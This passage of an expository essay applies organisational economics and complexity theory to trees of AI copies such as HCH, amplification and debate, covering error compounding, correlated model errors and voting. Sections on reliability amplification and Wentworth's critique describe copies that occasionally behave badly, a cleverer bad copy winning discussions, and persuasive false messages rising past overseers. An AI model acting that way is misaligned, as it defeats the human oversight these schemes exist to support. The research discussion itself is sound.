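Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. An encrypted letter may contain all the information in the original and still be useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the prediction methods a reader can use. On this definition, computation can "create usable information", for example by decrypting a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality because processing adds no new information but can make existing information easier to use.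 A node with a small reading limit can therefore learn more from a good summary of a hundred-page contract than from the contract itself, even though the summary contains less information.

### Where to divide a task

How much is lost depends largely on how the documents are divided. If the archivist assigns them to ten nodes at random, two contradictory documents have about a 10% chance of reaching the same node. If documents mostly contradict others about the same family, and the archivist divides them by family, the ten nodes may find most of the contradictions without any extra copies.

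Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts (Simon, 1962, as summarised in Waites, 2026, *Artificial Organisations*). In the short run the parts behave almost independently, and in the long run each affects the others only through its overall behaviour. A manager can then deal with a part using a few aggregate figures, which are roughly what a compact summary would contain.

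Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. The first assembles each watch in a single sequence and must start again after every interruption. The second builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption ruins only the unit being assembled. Waites gives the second watchmaker's advantage as roughly four thousandfold. A direct calculation with a 1% chance of interruption at each step gives about two thousandfold, with about 2.3 million steps per watch for the first watchmaker and 1,170 for the second. The second watchmaker makes 111 assemblies per watch, the same as the number of nodes in the archive tree. But the parable assumes that a watch can be divided into stable units, and the second method has no advantage when such units don't exist.

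In 1980, Jacques Crémer gave a more precise rule for drawing boundaries, which Garicano and Prat describe. In his model, a firm must group many basic units into divisions. The units supply goods to one another, and each has uncertain costs. A division can observe what happens to its own units and adjust transfers between them, but the firm must fix transfers between divisions in advance. Crémer showed that the best grouping minimises the variance of transfers between divisions, making them as predictable as possible.

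The rule depends on how predictable the dealings between two units are, not on their volume. Suppose a bakery takes exactly 100 sacks of flour a week from a mill, and exchanges anything from zero to ten vans a day with a delivery depot. The mill can be in another division, because a standing order covers everything the two sides need to tell each other. The bakery and the depot belong together because the number of vans varies, even if the vans are worth far less than the flour. For a tree of workers, the rule implies that two subtasks can safely go to different nodes if the person writing the instructions can state in advance what each will need from the other.

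Some tasks have no good boundary along which to split them. Garicano and Prat discuss a model by Qian, Roland and Xu in which a car's engine has to fit its body, but using the same transmission in every model saves money. Grouping staff by car makes it easier to match engines to bodies, and grouping them by component makes it easier to standardise transmissions. Either way, some important connections cross a boundary between groups. We need evidence from actual firms to know how often real tasks have good interfaces, meaning agreed boundaries that specify what each side must tell the other.

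### Acting on local news

When connections do cross a boundary, a worker who discovers something has to decide how far to depart from the plan. Dessein and Santos (2006) modelled this decision in *Adaptive Organizations*. In their model, an organisation has n tasks and gives t of them to each worker. Every task has a main action, which should suit local conditions that only the worker assigned to it sees. Each of the other tasks includes a supporting action that should match that main action. In a camera project, for instance, the shutter's designer wants the best possible shutter, and everyone else has to leave the right amount of room for it.

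Workers tell each other what they have found, but a message gets through only with probability p, and the sender never learns whether it did. A colleague who misses the message assumes that conditions are as expected. Let θ̂ be the expected condition, θ the actual one and a the worker's action. The weights φ and β measure the importance of adapting to local conditions and of coordinating with others. The worker's expected loss is

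φ(a − θ)² + β(n − t)(1 − p)(a − θ̂)².

The first term penalises a poor fit with local conditions, and the second penalises mismatches with colleagues who missed the message. The best action is

a = θ̂ + [φ / (φ + β(n − t)(1 − p))] × (θ − θ̂).

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the news that the worker should act on. If φ and β are equal, it takes these values:

| Arrangement | 99% of messages arrive | 90% arrive | 50% arrive |
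|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, one per worker | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| Ten tasks, five per worker | 95% | 67% | 29% |
| A hundred tasks, one per worker | 50% | 9% | 2% |

Suppose the plan allows 100 mm for a part and its designer finds that 110 mm would be ideal. With ten designers and 90% of messages arriving, the designer should choose about 105 mm. With 50% arriving, the right choice is just under 102 mm, even though the designer knows for certain that it is a poor fit. That is 18% of the way to the ideal size, and the organisation captures the same share of the local knowledge's value, losing 82% of what it could have gained with perfect communication. Better judgement about shutters would not recover this loss, because the designer is already making the right choice given the unreliable messages.

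Dessein and Santos quote an account of camera design at Kodak in which designers did not hold back in this way. Groups worked on all the parts at once from one basic design. They made changes along the way, often improvements, without telling the other groups, and the subsystems usually failed to fit together at the end.

Giving each worker more tasks makes coordination easier, because a worker can always coordinate with themselves, but it sacrifices some of the benefits of specialisation. Dessein and Santos found that organisations tend towards one of two extremes, either narrow jobs with little communication and rigid plans, or broad jobs with a lot of communication and freedom to adapt. Intermediate designs tend to do worse because broader jobs help little when workers have little freedom, and workers can use freedom better when their jobs are broader. Better communication can therefore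 lead a firm to broaden jobs, by making it worthwhile to abandon a rigid plan.

In the simplest trees of self-contained subtasks, nodes working on neighbouring subtasks can communicate only through the node above. If that node relays nothing until the work is finished, p is zero, and in the ten-task example each node should act on only 10% of its news. Such a tree suits tasks where the plan written at the top is already nearly right.

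The models of fast hierarchies mostly leave out interactions of this kind. Dessein and Santos (2003) name one exception in *The Demand for Coordination*, an earlier version of their work. The exception is *The decentralization of information processing in the presence of interactions* (Vayanos, 2003), which models an organisation that uses a hierarchy to assemble a portfolio of risky investments. How much an investment adds to the risk of the portfolio depends on the other investments in it. Two holdings that each have a variance of 1 have a combined variance of 3.8 if their correlation is 0.9, but only 0.2 if it is −0.9. A thousand investments have 499,500 such correlations, as many as there are pairs of documents in the archive.

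Agents in Vayanos's model also lose useful information when they aggregate what they know. In the typical optimal hierarchy, every agent has one subordinate, forming a chain. Ability is worth at least as much at the bottom as at the top. Both results can reverse if agents gain from specialising. A chain is nearly the opposite of the trees that minimise delay in Radner's model, where many managers work in parallel. When parts of a decision interact strongly, the best arrangement may therefore give up much of a tree's speed.

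### Shared codes and translators

A message is useful only if the recipient understands it. Crémer, Garicano and Prat modelled the vocabulary an organisation uses, and Garicano and Prat summarise this work with the example of a salesman and an engineer. The salesman describes a client's problem using one of a limited number of words, and the engineer then has to work out exactly what the problem is. A broad word covers many possible problems, so it leaves the engineer more to do. The best vocabulary therefore has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

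Suppose problems lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the code has only two words, and higher-numbered problems are more common, with a density of 2z at point z. Cutting the scale in the middle gives an average diagnosis cost of 0.5. The best cut, at about 0.61, gives the more common problems the narrower word and reduces the cost to about 0.47.

A second salesman and engineer serve clients who mostly have low-numbered problems, and their best code has its cut at about 0.39. If the two teams want to help each other when one is overloaded, they need a common code. The best common code has its cut in the middle, which doesn't suit either team very well. Whether to share a code depends on how often help is useful. Suppose each salesman finds no client with probability p, two with probability p, and one otherwise. If diagnosis costs 1.5 times the width of the word and solving a problem earns 1, a common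 code is more profitable only when p is above about 34%. Below that, the teams do better with separate codes, even though some clients go unserved while the other team's engineer is idle.

A firm can also keep both codes and hire a translator, a superior who receives a description in one code, works out the problem and describes it in the other. This is worthwhile if the translator's fixed cost is low enough and diagnosis costs are intermediate. A common code is better when diagnosis costs are very low, and translation is too expensive when they are very high.

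Copies of one person or model start with the same general vocabulary, so they avoid part of this problem. They may still need shorthand for a particular project. A node that has read 80 letters about a family can use the phrase "the second loan" without ambiguity, but a copy that hasn't read them won't know which loan is meant. The asker has to explain the phrase or send a pointer to the letters, and either option uses up some of the limited amount the recipient can read.

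### Experts above or copies below

Hierarchies are also useful because some people know things that others don't. In a model that Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers face problems of varying rarity, and each type of problem costs c to learn. A worker on their own learns the most common types and stops when a type's frequency falls to c. In an organisation, n workers can pass the problems they can't solve to a manager, who learns rarer types. The manager can use this knowledge on problems from all n workers, so it is worth learning types up to n times rarer than a worker on their own would learn.

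Each question takes up a fraction h of the time the manager has for one round of work, whether or not the manager knows the answer. If workers can solve a share F of problems themselves, a manager can support

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

of them. When each question takes 10% of the manager's time and workers solve 80% of problems, one manager can support 50 workers. If workers solve only 60%, the number falls to 25. With more levels, problems move upwards until they reach someone who can solve them, and the people at the top deal only with the most unusual ones. Garicano and Prat quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors: "I work fairly hard, but it is on exceptions".

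Workers at the bottom of a hierarchy learn more and ask for help less when learning becomes easier, whereas easier communication leads them to learn less and send more problems up.

In HCH, the idealised tree in which a person consults copies of themselves, questions go down to copies who know no more than the asker. Garicano's hierarchy would gain nothing from such helpers. Suppose 50 workers have one problem each and can each solve 80% of the problems they meet. They would solve 40 on average, and a manager who knew only what they knew would solve none of the remaining ten. If the manager worked on a separate problem instead, the 51 people would solve 40.8 on average. A copy can add time and attention, and can read documents that the asker has no room for, but it can add knowledge the asker lacks only by finding it written down or working it out. Garicano's model is about tacit knowledge,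 which is hard to write down.

A person in HCH who is stuck also needs some idea of how the solution will go before asking for help, because they have to divide the problem into questions that a copy could answer. Garicano's workers can hand over a whole problem without understanding it, as long as someone above them does. However, Garicano's problems are independent, so the model leaves out the coordination costs that arise when one worker's solution has to fit another's.

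## When errors accumulate and when redundancy removes them

Workers in Garicano's model always know when they have failed to solve a problem, so they can pass it on. Real workers also give wrong answers without noticing, and the nodes above them may build on those answers. Suppose a task takes n steps, every step must be right, and each step independently succeeds with probability p. The task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

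Small gains in accuracy on each step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a worker can complete. A worker with 99% accuracy has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, and 99.9% accuracy raises that to 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies this to language models, where such gains can look trivial on short tests.

The number of nodes that must be right depends on the question. If each of the archive's 111 nodes is right 99% of the time, the total owed is right only about 33% of the time, because a mistake anywhere changes the sum. Identifying the largest debt is more reliable if nodes only overlook items, because that debt passes through only three nodes on its way to the top, so the answer is right about 97% of the time. But if nodes can also misread $1,000 as $1,000,000, a mistake anywhere can make the answer wrong.

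The formula also assumes that errors are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that without this assumption, the chance of completing 100 steps at 99% accuracy can be anything from zero, if every attempt contains exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few attempts. Real errors often cluster. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that AI agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of long tasks but only 44% in the last third, and rarely recovered after a first mistake.

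Other data seem to point the opposite way. In 2025 Toby Ord observed that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task explained AI agents' results well, but a year later he concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Such results are hard to interpret because the average risk can fall even when the risk within each task is constant, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per step on half its tasks and a 10% risk on the rest. The average risk starts at 5.5%, but after 20 steps most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the surviving tasks is about 2.2%. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model", which seems about right.

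### What each level loses

Williamson (1967) made a similar calculation for firms in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. He assumed that only a fraction α of a subordinate's work serves the aims of the manager directly above, and that later levels never recover what an earlier one lost. In a hierarchy with n levels, the share of work at the bottom that serves the aims of the person at the top is therefore αⁿ⁻¹. If α is 90%, this share is 81% with three levels and 53% with seven.

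The exponent in Williamson's loss counts levels, while the exponent in pⁿ counts steps. With a span of ten, a million workers need only seven levels, so Williamson's loss grows much more slowly with the size of the organisation. The loss is also partial. A firm can still function when only half its work is useful, whereas a single wrong figure makes the archive's total wrong.

The loss represents two problems. First, messages change as people repeat them. Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version. Second, a manager can take in only so much information, so one who oversees a larger organisation gets less detail about each part. Both problems occur even when everyone has the same aims, though conflicting aims make them worse. α therefore reflects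 more than disobedience, and a tree of cooperative copies would also have losses of this kind.

Accumulated errors can limit a firm's size. Suppose a worker would earn the firm twice their wage if all their efforts served its aims. If α is 90%, a worker in a firm with seven levels earns the firm 106% of their wage. An eighth level reduces this to 96%, so the firm would lose money on every worker even if its managers cost nothing.

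However, using a single value of α for every kind of message is a simplification. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of controlling staff. Control over their output passed through three levels with little loss, while control over their behavior showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. This fits the archive example, where a sum is easy to pass on intact but an instruction to look for anything suspicious is not.

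### Second hurdles and second chances

Levels can also remove errors if their job is to check. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two screeners in turn. In a polyarchy, either screener can accept it alone, so a rejected project gets a second chance.

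Suppose each screener accepts 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. A good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 1. The last three columns give the expected profit from 100 projects:

| Rule | Good accepted | Bad accepted | 10 good, 90 bad | 50 good, 50 bad | 90 good, 10 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 20% | −10 | 30 | 70 |
| Both of two | 64% | 4% | 2.8 | 30 | 57.2 |
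| Either of two | 96% | 36% | −22.8 | 30 | 82.8 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | −0.4 | 39.6 | 79.6 |

Adding a second screener gains nothing when half the projects are good, because each rule only trades one kind of mistake for the other. The hierarchy is better when most projects are bad, and the polyarchy is better when most are good. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives the general rule that a committee should accept a project at the smallest number of approvals that makes its expected profit positive. With only ten good projects in 100, a committee of three should require all three approvals, which raises the profit to 4.4.

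Hierarchies are risky for unfamiliar ideas, since each screener may be very likely to reject even an excellent one. Sah mentions Black and Scholes's celebrated paper on pricing financial derivatives, which two economics journals rejected before one of them accepted it.

Trees of workers use both rules. Ought's stricter form of factored evaluation is a hierarchy, because it accepts a claim only if every step passes. If an argument has 20 sound steps and each judge accepts a sound step 95% of the time, the argument passes only 36% of the time. If one of the 20 steps is unsound and its judge accepts unsound steps 20% of the time, the argument passes about 8% of the time. This calculation doesn't cover arguments whose flaw no judge can locate in any one step. The search for contradictions in the archive is a polyarchy, because one node's report is enough. If each of the hundred bottom nodes raises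 a false alarm 1% of the time, the search has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Combining the rules reduces both kinds of mistake. If four screeners work in two pairs, and a project is accepted when both members of either pair approve, they accept 87% of good projects and 8% of bad ones. Replacing each screener with such a group of four, which takes 16 people, raises the first figure to 94% and lowers the second to 1%. The Moore–Shannon theorem, from the theory of reliable machines, shows that enough unreliable parts can make a system as reliable as anyone likes. Sah doubted that organisations could make much use of it, partly because of the cost and partly because people also make mistakes when they communicate and can mislead each other.

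### Voting at every step

When a question has one right answer, the simplest form of redundancy is a vote. Several copies of a worker do each step, and only the majority's answer is passed to the next step. If each copy errs independently with probability ε, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε = 1%, this is about 0.03%, more than 30 times lower than the error rate of a single copy.

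Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance at each step of a correlated error, which all the copies make together. Over 1,000 steps, the chances of success are:

| Copies per step | Independent errors only | With the shared error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 74% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 36.4% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 36.8% |

If errors are independent, even a very long task needs few copies of each step. Nine copies per step would give about 99% success over a million steps, and language models have finished a puzzle of more than a million steps using a similar method. The last column includes an error that all copies share, so no number of copies can raise success there above 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This shared error is ten times rarer than the errors each copy makes alone, but at five copies it already causes nearly all the failures.

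The votes have to take place during the task. In a task of 100 steps at 99% accuracy per step, voting among three copies at each step gives 97% success. Three workers who each do the whole task and vote only at the end use the same amount of computation, but at least two of them are right only 30% of the time, which is worse than the 37% for one worker alone. Wrong final answers might differ from each other, in which case the right one could win with fewer than half the votes. Decomposition therefore has an advantage because it creates points at which workers can compare intermediate results, provided those results are easy to compare.

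A tree also has to pass votes upwards without losing information. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) worked through all 512 ways that nine voters can be right or wrong. If each voter errs 20% of the time, a simple majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If the voters form three groups and each group reports only which side won, the result is wrong in 3.02% of cases, for the same reason that a median of medians can be wrong. Reporting the number of votes on each side removes the difference, because the counts can be added up to find the overall majority.

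### Errors that copies share

A worker with an average accuracy of 99% may have a 1% risk of error on every question, or may always get the same one question in a hundred wrong. Voting among copies greatly reduces errors in the first case but does nothing in the second. If a copy errs on some question 60% of the time, voting makes an error more likely, because a majority of three copies errs about 65% of the time.

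Language models often repeat the same errors when asked again. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation between the samples' errors was 1.00 (the mean was 0.84), and voting among three samples gave almost no benefit. The average error correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6.

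These figures come from a model in which each judge's assessment has a part common to all judges and a part of its own, and the correlation ρ is the common part's share of the variance. If each judge is right with probability p above one half, the error of an unlimited number of judges voting by majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p at 80% and ρ at 0.6, an infinite committee would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge. With p at 99%, the error would be about 0.13%, which is slightly more than the shared error in the table and would hold success over 1,000 steps to about 26%. That is an extrapolation, since Li and Hai measured the correlation on particular tests, and it may be quite different for tiny routine steps.

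Mixing models helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The problem may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Agreement was also higher between models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

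When voters share misleading evidence, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In one version of Krishnamaneni and Kurni's calculation, nine voters share misleading evidence in 10% of cases, and each is wrong in 90% of those cases. Unanimous votes are then wrong 24% of the time, twice the rate for all votes. If a good checker can review only about a quarter of the cases, picking the closest votes works worse than picking at random, and starting with the unanimous votes works best.

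Team theory suggests why identical workers are nevertheless attractive. Garicano and Prat review results by Crémer and Prat in which a firm should hire people who see the world the same way if their actions need to fit together, and differently if one person's action can substitute for another's. For example, parts still fit together when their two designers make the same measuring error, but a second judge who shares the first one's error will approve the same bad argument. A tree needs both coordination and checking, so using one kind of worker for everything is probably a mistake.

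### Reliability amplification

Christiano saw early on that amplification could make a system less reliable. If a decision depends on ten copies, each with a 1% chance of behaving badly, and any one of them can ruin it, the decision goes wrong nearly 10% of the time. Repeating this in every round of IDA would soon push the risk towards 100%. He proposes reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that behaves well more often than a single copy.

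In the basic scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being bad. Two or more will be bad about 0.03% of the time, and we count those cases as failures. Exactly one will be bad about 2.9% of the time. If the good copies can't tell which proposals are good, the bad copy wins a third of these cases and the overall risk stays at about 1%. If they can limit it to a tenth of these cases, the risk falls to about 0.3%. The scheme therefore reduces risk only if good copies can recognise each other's work better than chance.

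Alternating the two kinds of amplification reduces errors only if the starting risk is below a threshold. Suppose each round first combines ten copies, any of which can ruin the result, and then takes an error-free majority vote of three such groups. A starting risk of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one round and 0.003% after two. A starting risk of 1% rises to 2.6% and then to 13%. The threshold is about 0.35%, so reliability amplification can keep errors down only if the worker is already quite reliable.

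Christiano identified several ways in which this is harder than voting on sums:

- Good copies may choose different good actions. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies choose at random and can't recognise each other's good answers, the risk never falls below 1%.
- An action may make sense only as part of a plan in one copy's head. Once the group adopts it, the others can't take over if that copy later fails, unless all three have built a shared version of the plan.
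- A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may win the discussion.
- Time spent arguing is time not spent on the problem.

The scheme is meant to handle occasional lapses. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines being struck on one day in a million by "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn", and points out that two people in a large group are very unlikely to have such a day at once. He treats a situation that affects every copy as a separate problem, called security amplification.

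### When every vote is right and the answer is wrong

Voting at a node can't correct a mistake made above it. If the person asking for the total owed meant debts still outstanding, but the top node asks for every debt recorded, all the copies below will add up the wrong figures, even if their arithmetic is right. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the error begins earlier, because a question written in English is an imperfect stand-in for what the person wants to know. Nodes lower in the tree can't check the question against what the person meant.

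A bad split is even harder to detect. If two contradictory documents go to different nodes, each node can correctly report that its own documents are consistent, and five copies of each node would all report the same thing. The final answer is then wrong even though no node made an error.

Faults in plans appear to be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and trace each failure to its origin. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy, so restoring an agent's earlier state would only have repeated it. In 72% of runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in most of these no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often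 teams catch such mistakes in time.

Distillation adds errors of its own, because a model never imitates its source perfectly. Suppose each round of IDA doubles the size of question a model can handle by combining two answers from the previous model, and each distillation makes 0.1% of otherwise correct answers wrong. After five rounds the model is right 97% of the time. After ten it is right 36% of the time, because it imitates a tree of 1,023 nodes that all had to be right. Copies of the distilled model are likely to share the same mistakes, so a vote among them may not help.

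Errors may do less damage than this for two reasons. Christiano and colleagues ran all the training processes at the same time in their 2018 experiments, so a model could unlearn an early mistake once its answers to smaller questions improved. Training on an overseer's ratings may also pass on fewer errors than training by imitation. A model that imitates an overseer who fails 1% of the time may learn to fail as often. If the model learns from ratings instead, those failures change its average reward only slightly, and it should still avoid actions that usually get a low rating. Neither parallel training nor learning from ratings helps with a mistake that the overseer makes consistently.

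### Persuasive mistakes on the way up

Wentworth also objects to HCH and similar trees because of how messages spread through them. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is convincing, the worker above may pass it on, whether or not it is true. A huge tree produces many such messages, and workers at each level forward the ones they find most compelling. The messages that reach the top have therefore been selected repeatedly for persuasiveness, even though every worker meant well.

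A made-up example shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose a seven-level tree has a million nodes at the bottom, 100 of which write false messages. Ninety of these messages are ordinary, and each node that receives one forwards it 10% of the time. The other ten are persuasive, and nodes forward them 80% of the time. A message must be forwarded five times to reach the top. On average, about three of the persuasive messages arrive, while the chance that any of the ordinary ones does is about one in a thousand. This assumes that the nodes decide independently. If they are copies of one another, a message that convinces one will probably convince them all, and would then reach the top every time.

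One way to limit accumulated errors is to give every node a pointer to the original question, so that it can compare its own task with the original wording. In Williamson's model, a misunderstanding at one level compounds at the next, but with this check it need not. Doing so uses some of each node's reading capacity and gives up part of the idea that subtasks should make sense without the wider task. The check also doesn't help if the original question was badly worded.

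Defenders of HCH also argue that a sensible person at the top wouldn't split an important question immediately. They would give the whole question to many independent teams, have other teams criticise the results, and spend perhaps 99% of the tree's effort on finding mistakes. An unlimited tree can do this, though a practical scheme such as IDA has much less room for it. Wentworth answers that more labour doesn't solve the underlying problem, because someone who can't tell real expertise from a good imitation also can't tell which critics to trust. Asking further copies only moves the problem down a level. The dispute is partly about whether a careful team at the top would think of the right precautions. This is hard to establish by watching the tree work, because an observer who doesn't know what the tree has overlooked won't notice the omission.

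How much critique helps depends on the critic. Aksu shows that when a checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by the rate at which the checker accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a worker is right 80% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, and accepted answers are right 97% of the time. A second checker with the same rates and independent errors would raise this to 99.7%. A checker that shares the worker's misunderstanding has a ratio close to 1 and adds almost nothing.

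Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that compares the evidence where several agents' reasoning diverges. The method works better than counting the agents' answers. But in *SLMJury* (2026), debates among small models acting as judges never did better than the strongest participant judging alone. Critique seems more useful when it directs attention to a specific disagreement than when it only gives models a chance to persuade each other.

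Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards could have addressed the faults in their 95 failed runs. They concluded that most of the faults could have been addressed by independent judges who read the neglected evidence, a task statement fixed at the start, or fresh checks of the agents' beliefs against their surroundings. Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards, so it is unknown how often they would have worked.

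Testing against the world has an advantage over gathering more opinions, because an experiment's outcome doesn't depend on how persuasive anyone's message was. Wentworth said that a tree able to run experiments would be considerably more promising, and that people watching for persuasive errors might resist them. But Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification largely for questions where experiments are slow or unavailable.

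## What an idealised tree of workers could compute

Researchers have proved that a tree of workers could solve a very wide range of problems if no node made mistakes and the tree could be as large as needed. Their proofs use complexity classes, which group problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with problem size.

### What a complexity class is

A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Adding up the archive's debts is in P. A problem is in NP if a yes answer is easy to check given the right evidence, even if that evidence is hard to find. Suppose the archive mentions 1,000 people, and someone asks whether it contains 50 who never did business with each other. A proposed group has only 1,225 pairs to check, but there are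 about 10⁸⁵ possible groups.

Larger complexity classes allow more time or memory. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains the problems that it can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, used these classes to estimate which problems a weak judge could settle under different kinds of supervision. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and put no limit on the ability of the AI systems. A judge working alone can settle problems in P, and a judge that checks one system's answers can settle problems in NP. If two systems debate with perfect play, and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. They warned that these results are "analogies only",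 since nobody expects real machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

### How a tree solves a game

A simple game shows how this works. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A node receives the question "Can the player to move win with this many stones?" and follows these instructions:

1. If no stones remain, answer no, because the opponent has just taken the last one.
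2. Otherwise, ask a copy the same question about each pile that a legal move could leave.
3. If any copy answers no, answer yes, because the player can leave the opponent in that losing position. If every copy answers yes, answer no.

A node given three stones delegates the cases of two stones and one stone. The player to move can win either case by taking every stone, so three stones is a losing position. Four stones is a winning position because the player can take one and leave the opponent with three.

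The same instructions work for Go with a limited number of turns, provided the nodes know the rules and scoring. Each node needs only one position and a one-word answer for each move, and no node needs to understand strategy. But a 20-turn game with ten legal moves in every position needs over 10²⁰ nodes.

Debate avoids building this tree. The two debaters play one game of 20 moves, and the judge checks the rules and the final score. If both play perfectly, the winner was right about who could win. Debate still depends on search, because the debaters have to be good enough to find the best moves. The proof by Irving and colleagues relies on the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as such a game.

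They also gave an example that looks more like an argument. Alice states how many primes are below a trillion and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 40 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

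Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, a judge needs to inspect at most log s + 3 bits of a suitable debate. For a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits.

### What greater depth adds

A tree whose depth grows only polynomially can solve only problems in PSPACE, even if it has exponentially many nodes, because a single worker could go through its branches one at a time and remember only the current path. Deeper trees can do more, and Evan Hubinger proved in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) that weak HCH, whose nodes exchange only short questions and answers, can solve every problem in EXP.

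In the proof, the nodes reconstruct a computer's run one step at a time. To work out what a memory cell contains after step i, a node needs a few facts about step i − 1, such as what the cell contained and what the computer was doing. It asks copies for these facts, they ask other copies about step i − 2, and so on back to the start. The questions stay short because even the number one trillion has only 13 digits. However, the tree needs about as many levels as the computation has steps, so a computation of a trillion steps would need about a trillion levels.

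Hubinger's list of results includes the following:

| Class | Problems it contains | Scheme that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating one person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Weak HCH |
| NEXP | Yes answers checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by a computer with no limit on time or memory | Strong HCH |

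In cross-examination, a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent about an earlier statement, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. Strong HCH can solve any problem in R because its nodes can use pointers to refer to texts of any length.

The proofs assume that the person carries out every polynomial-time method without error, that training produces a perfect model, and that each question has a definite answer. But a real person has a fixed amount of time and attention, and a complexity class only describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem. Sorting a list is in P, but nobody can sort a trillion names by hand, while many small puzzles from much harder classes are easy.

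Trees can also repeat a lot of work. In the stone game, a pile of 50 leads to about 53 billion questions, only 51 of them different, because copies keep asking questions that other copies have already answered. A shared record of answers would prevent this repetition, but basic HCH has none. If each node had a one-in-a-billion chance of making a mistake, this tree would contain about 53 mistakes.

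### Long reasoning in short texts

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves similar results for language models that can read only a limited amount at once. The model writes until it issues a call or a return. A call pauses the current text and opens a new one containing only a subquestion. A return deletes the working in the new text and adds only its answer to the paused one. Calls can lead to further calls, so many texts may be paused at once, but the model sees only the one it is working on. Because it works on one text at a time, this method reduces how much the model must read at once but doesn't save time.

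What the model can solve depends on how deeply calls can nest. Suppose each text can hold S tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and that S is at least the length of the original problem. Ignoring constant factors, the results are:

| Depth of calls | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| No calls | All problems that take S steps, but none that take much more than S² |
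| A fixed number of levels | Problems that need S units of memory |
| Unlimited | Problems that take up to 2 to the power of S steps |

If S can grow polynomially, these rows correspond to P, PSPACE and EXP. A fixed number of levels is no more powerful than working in one text and replacing it with a summary whenever it fills up. Yang and colleagues also proved that a more elaborate program for managing the calls can't do better under the same limits on text and depth, unless it uses more powerful models or tools.

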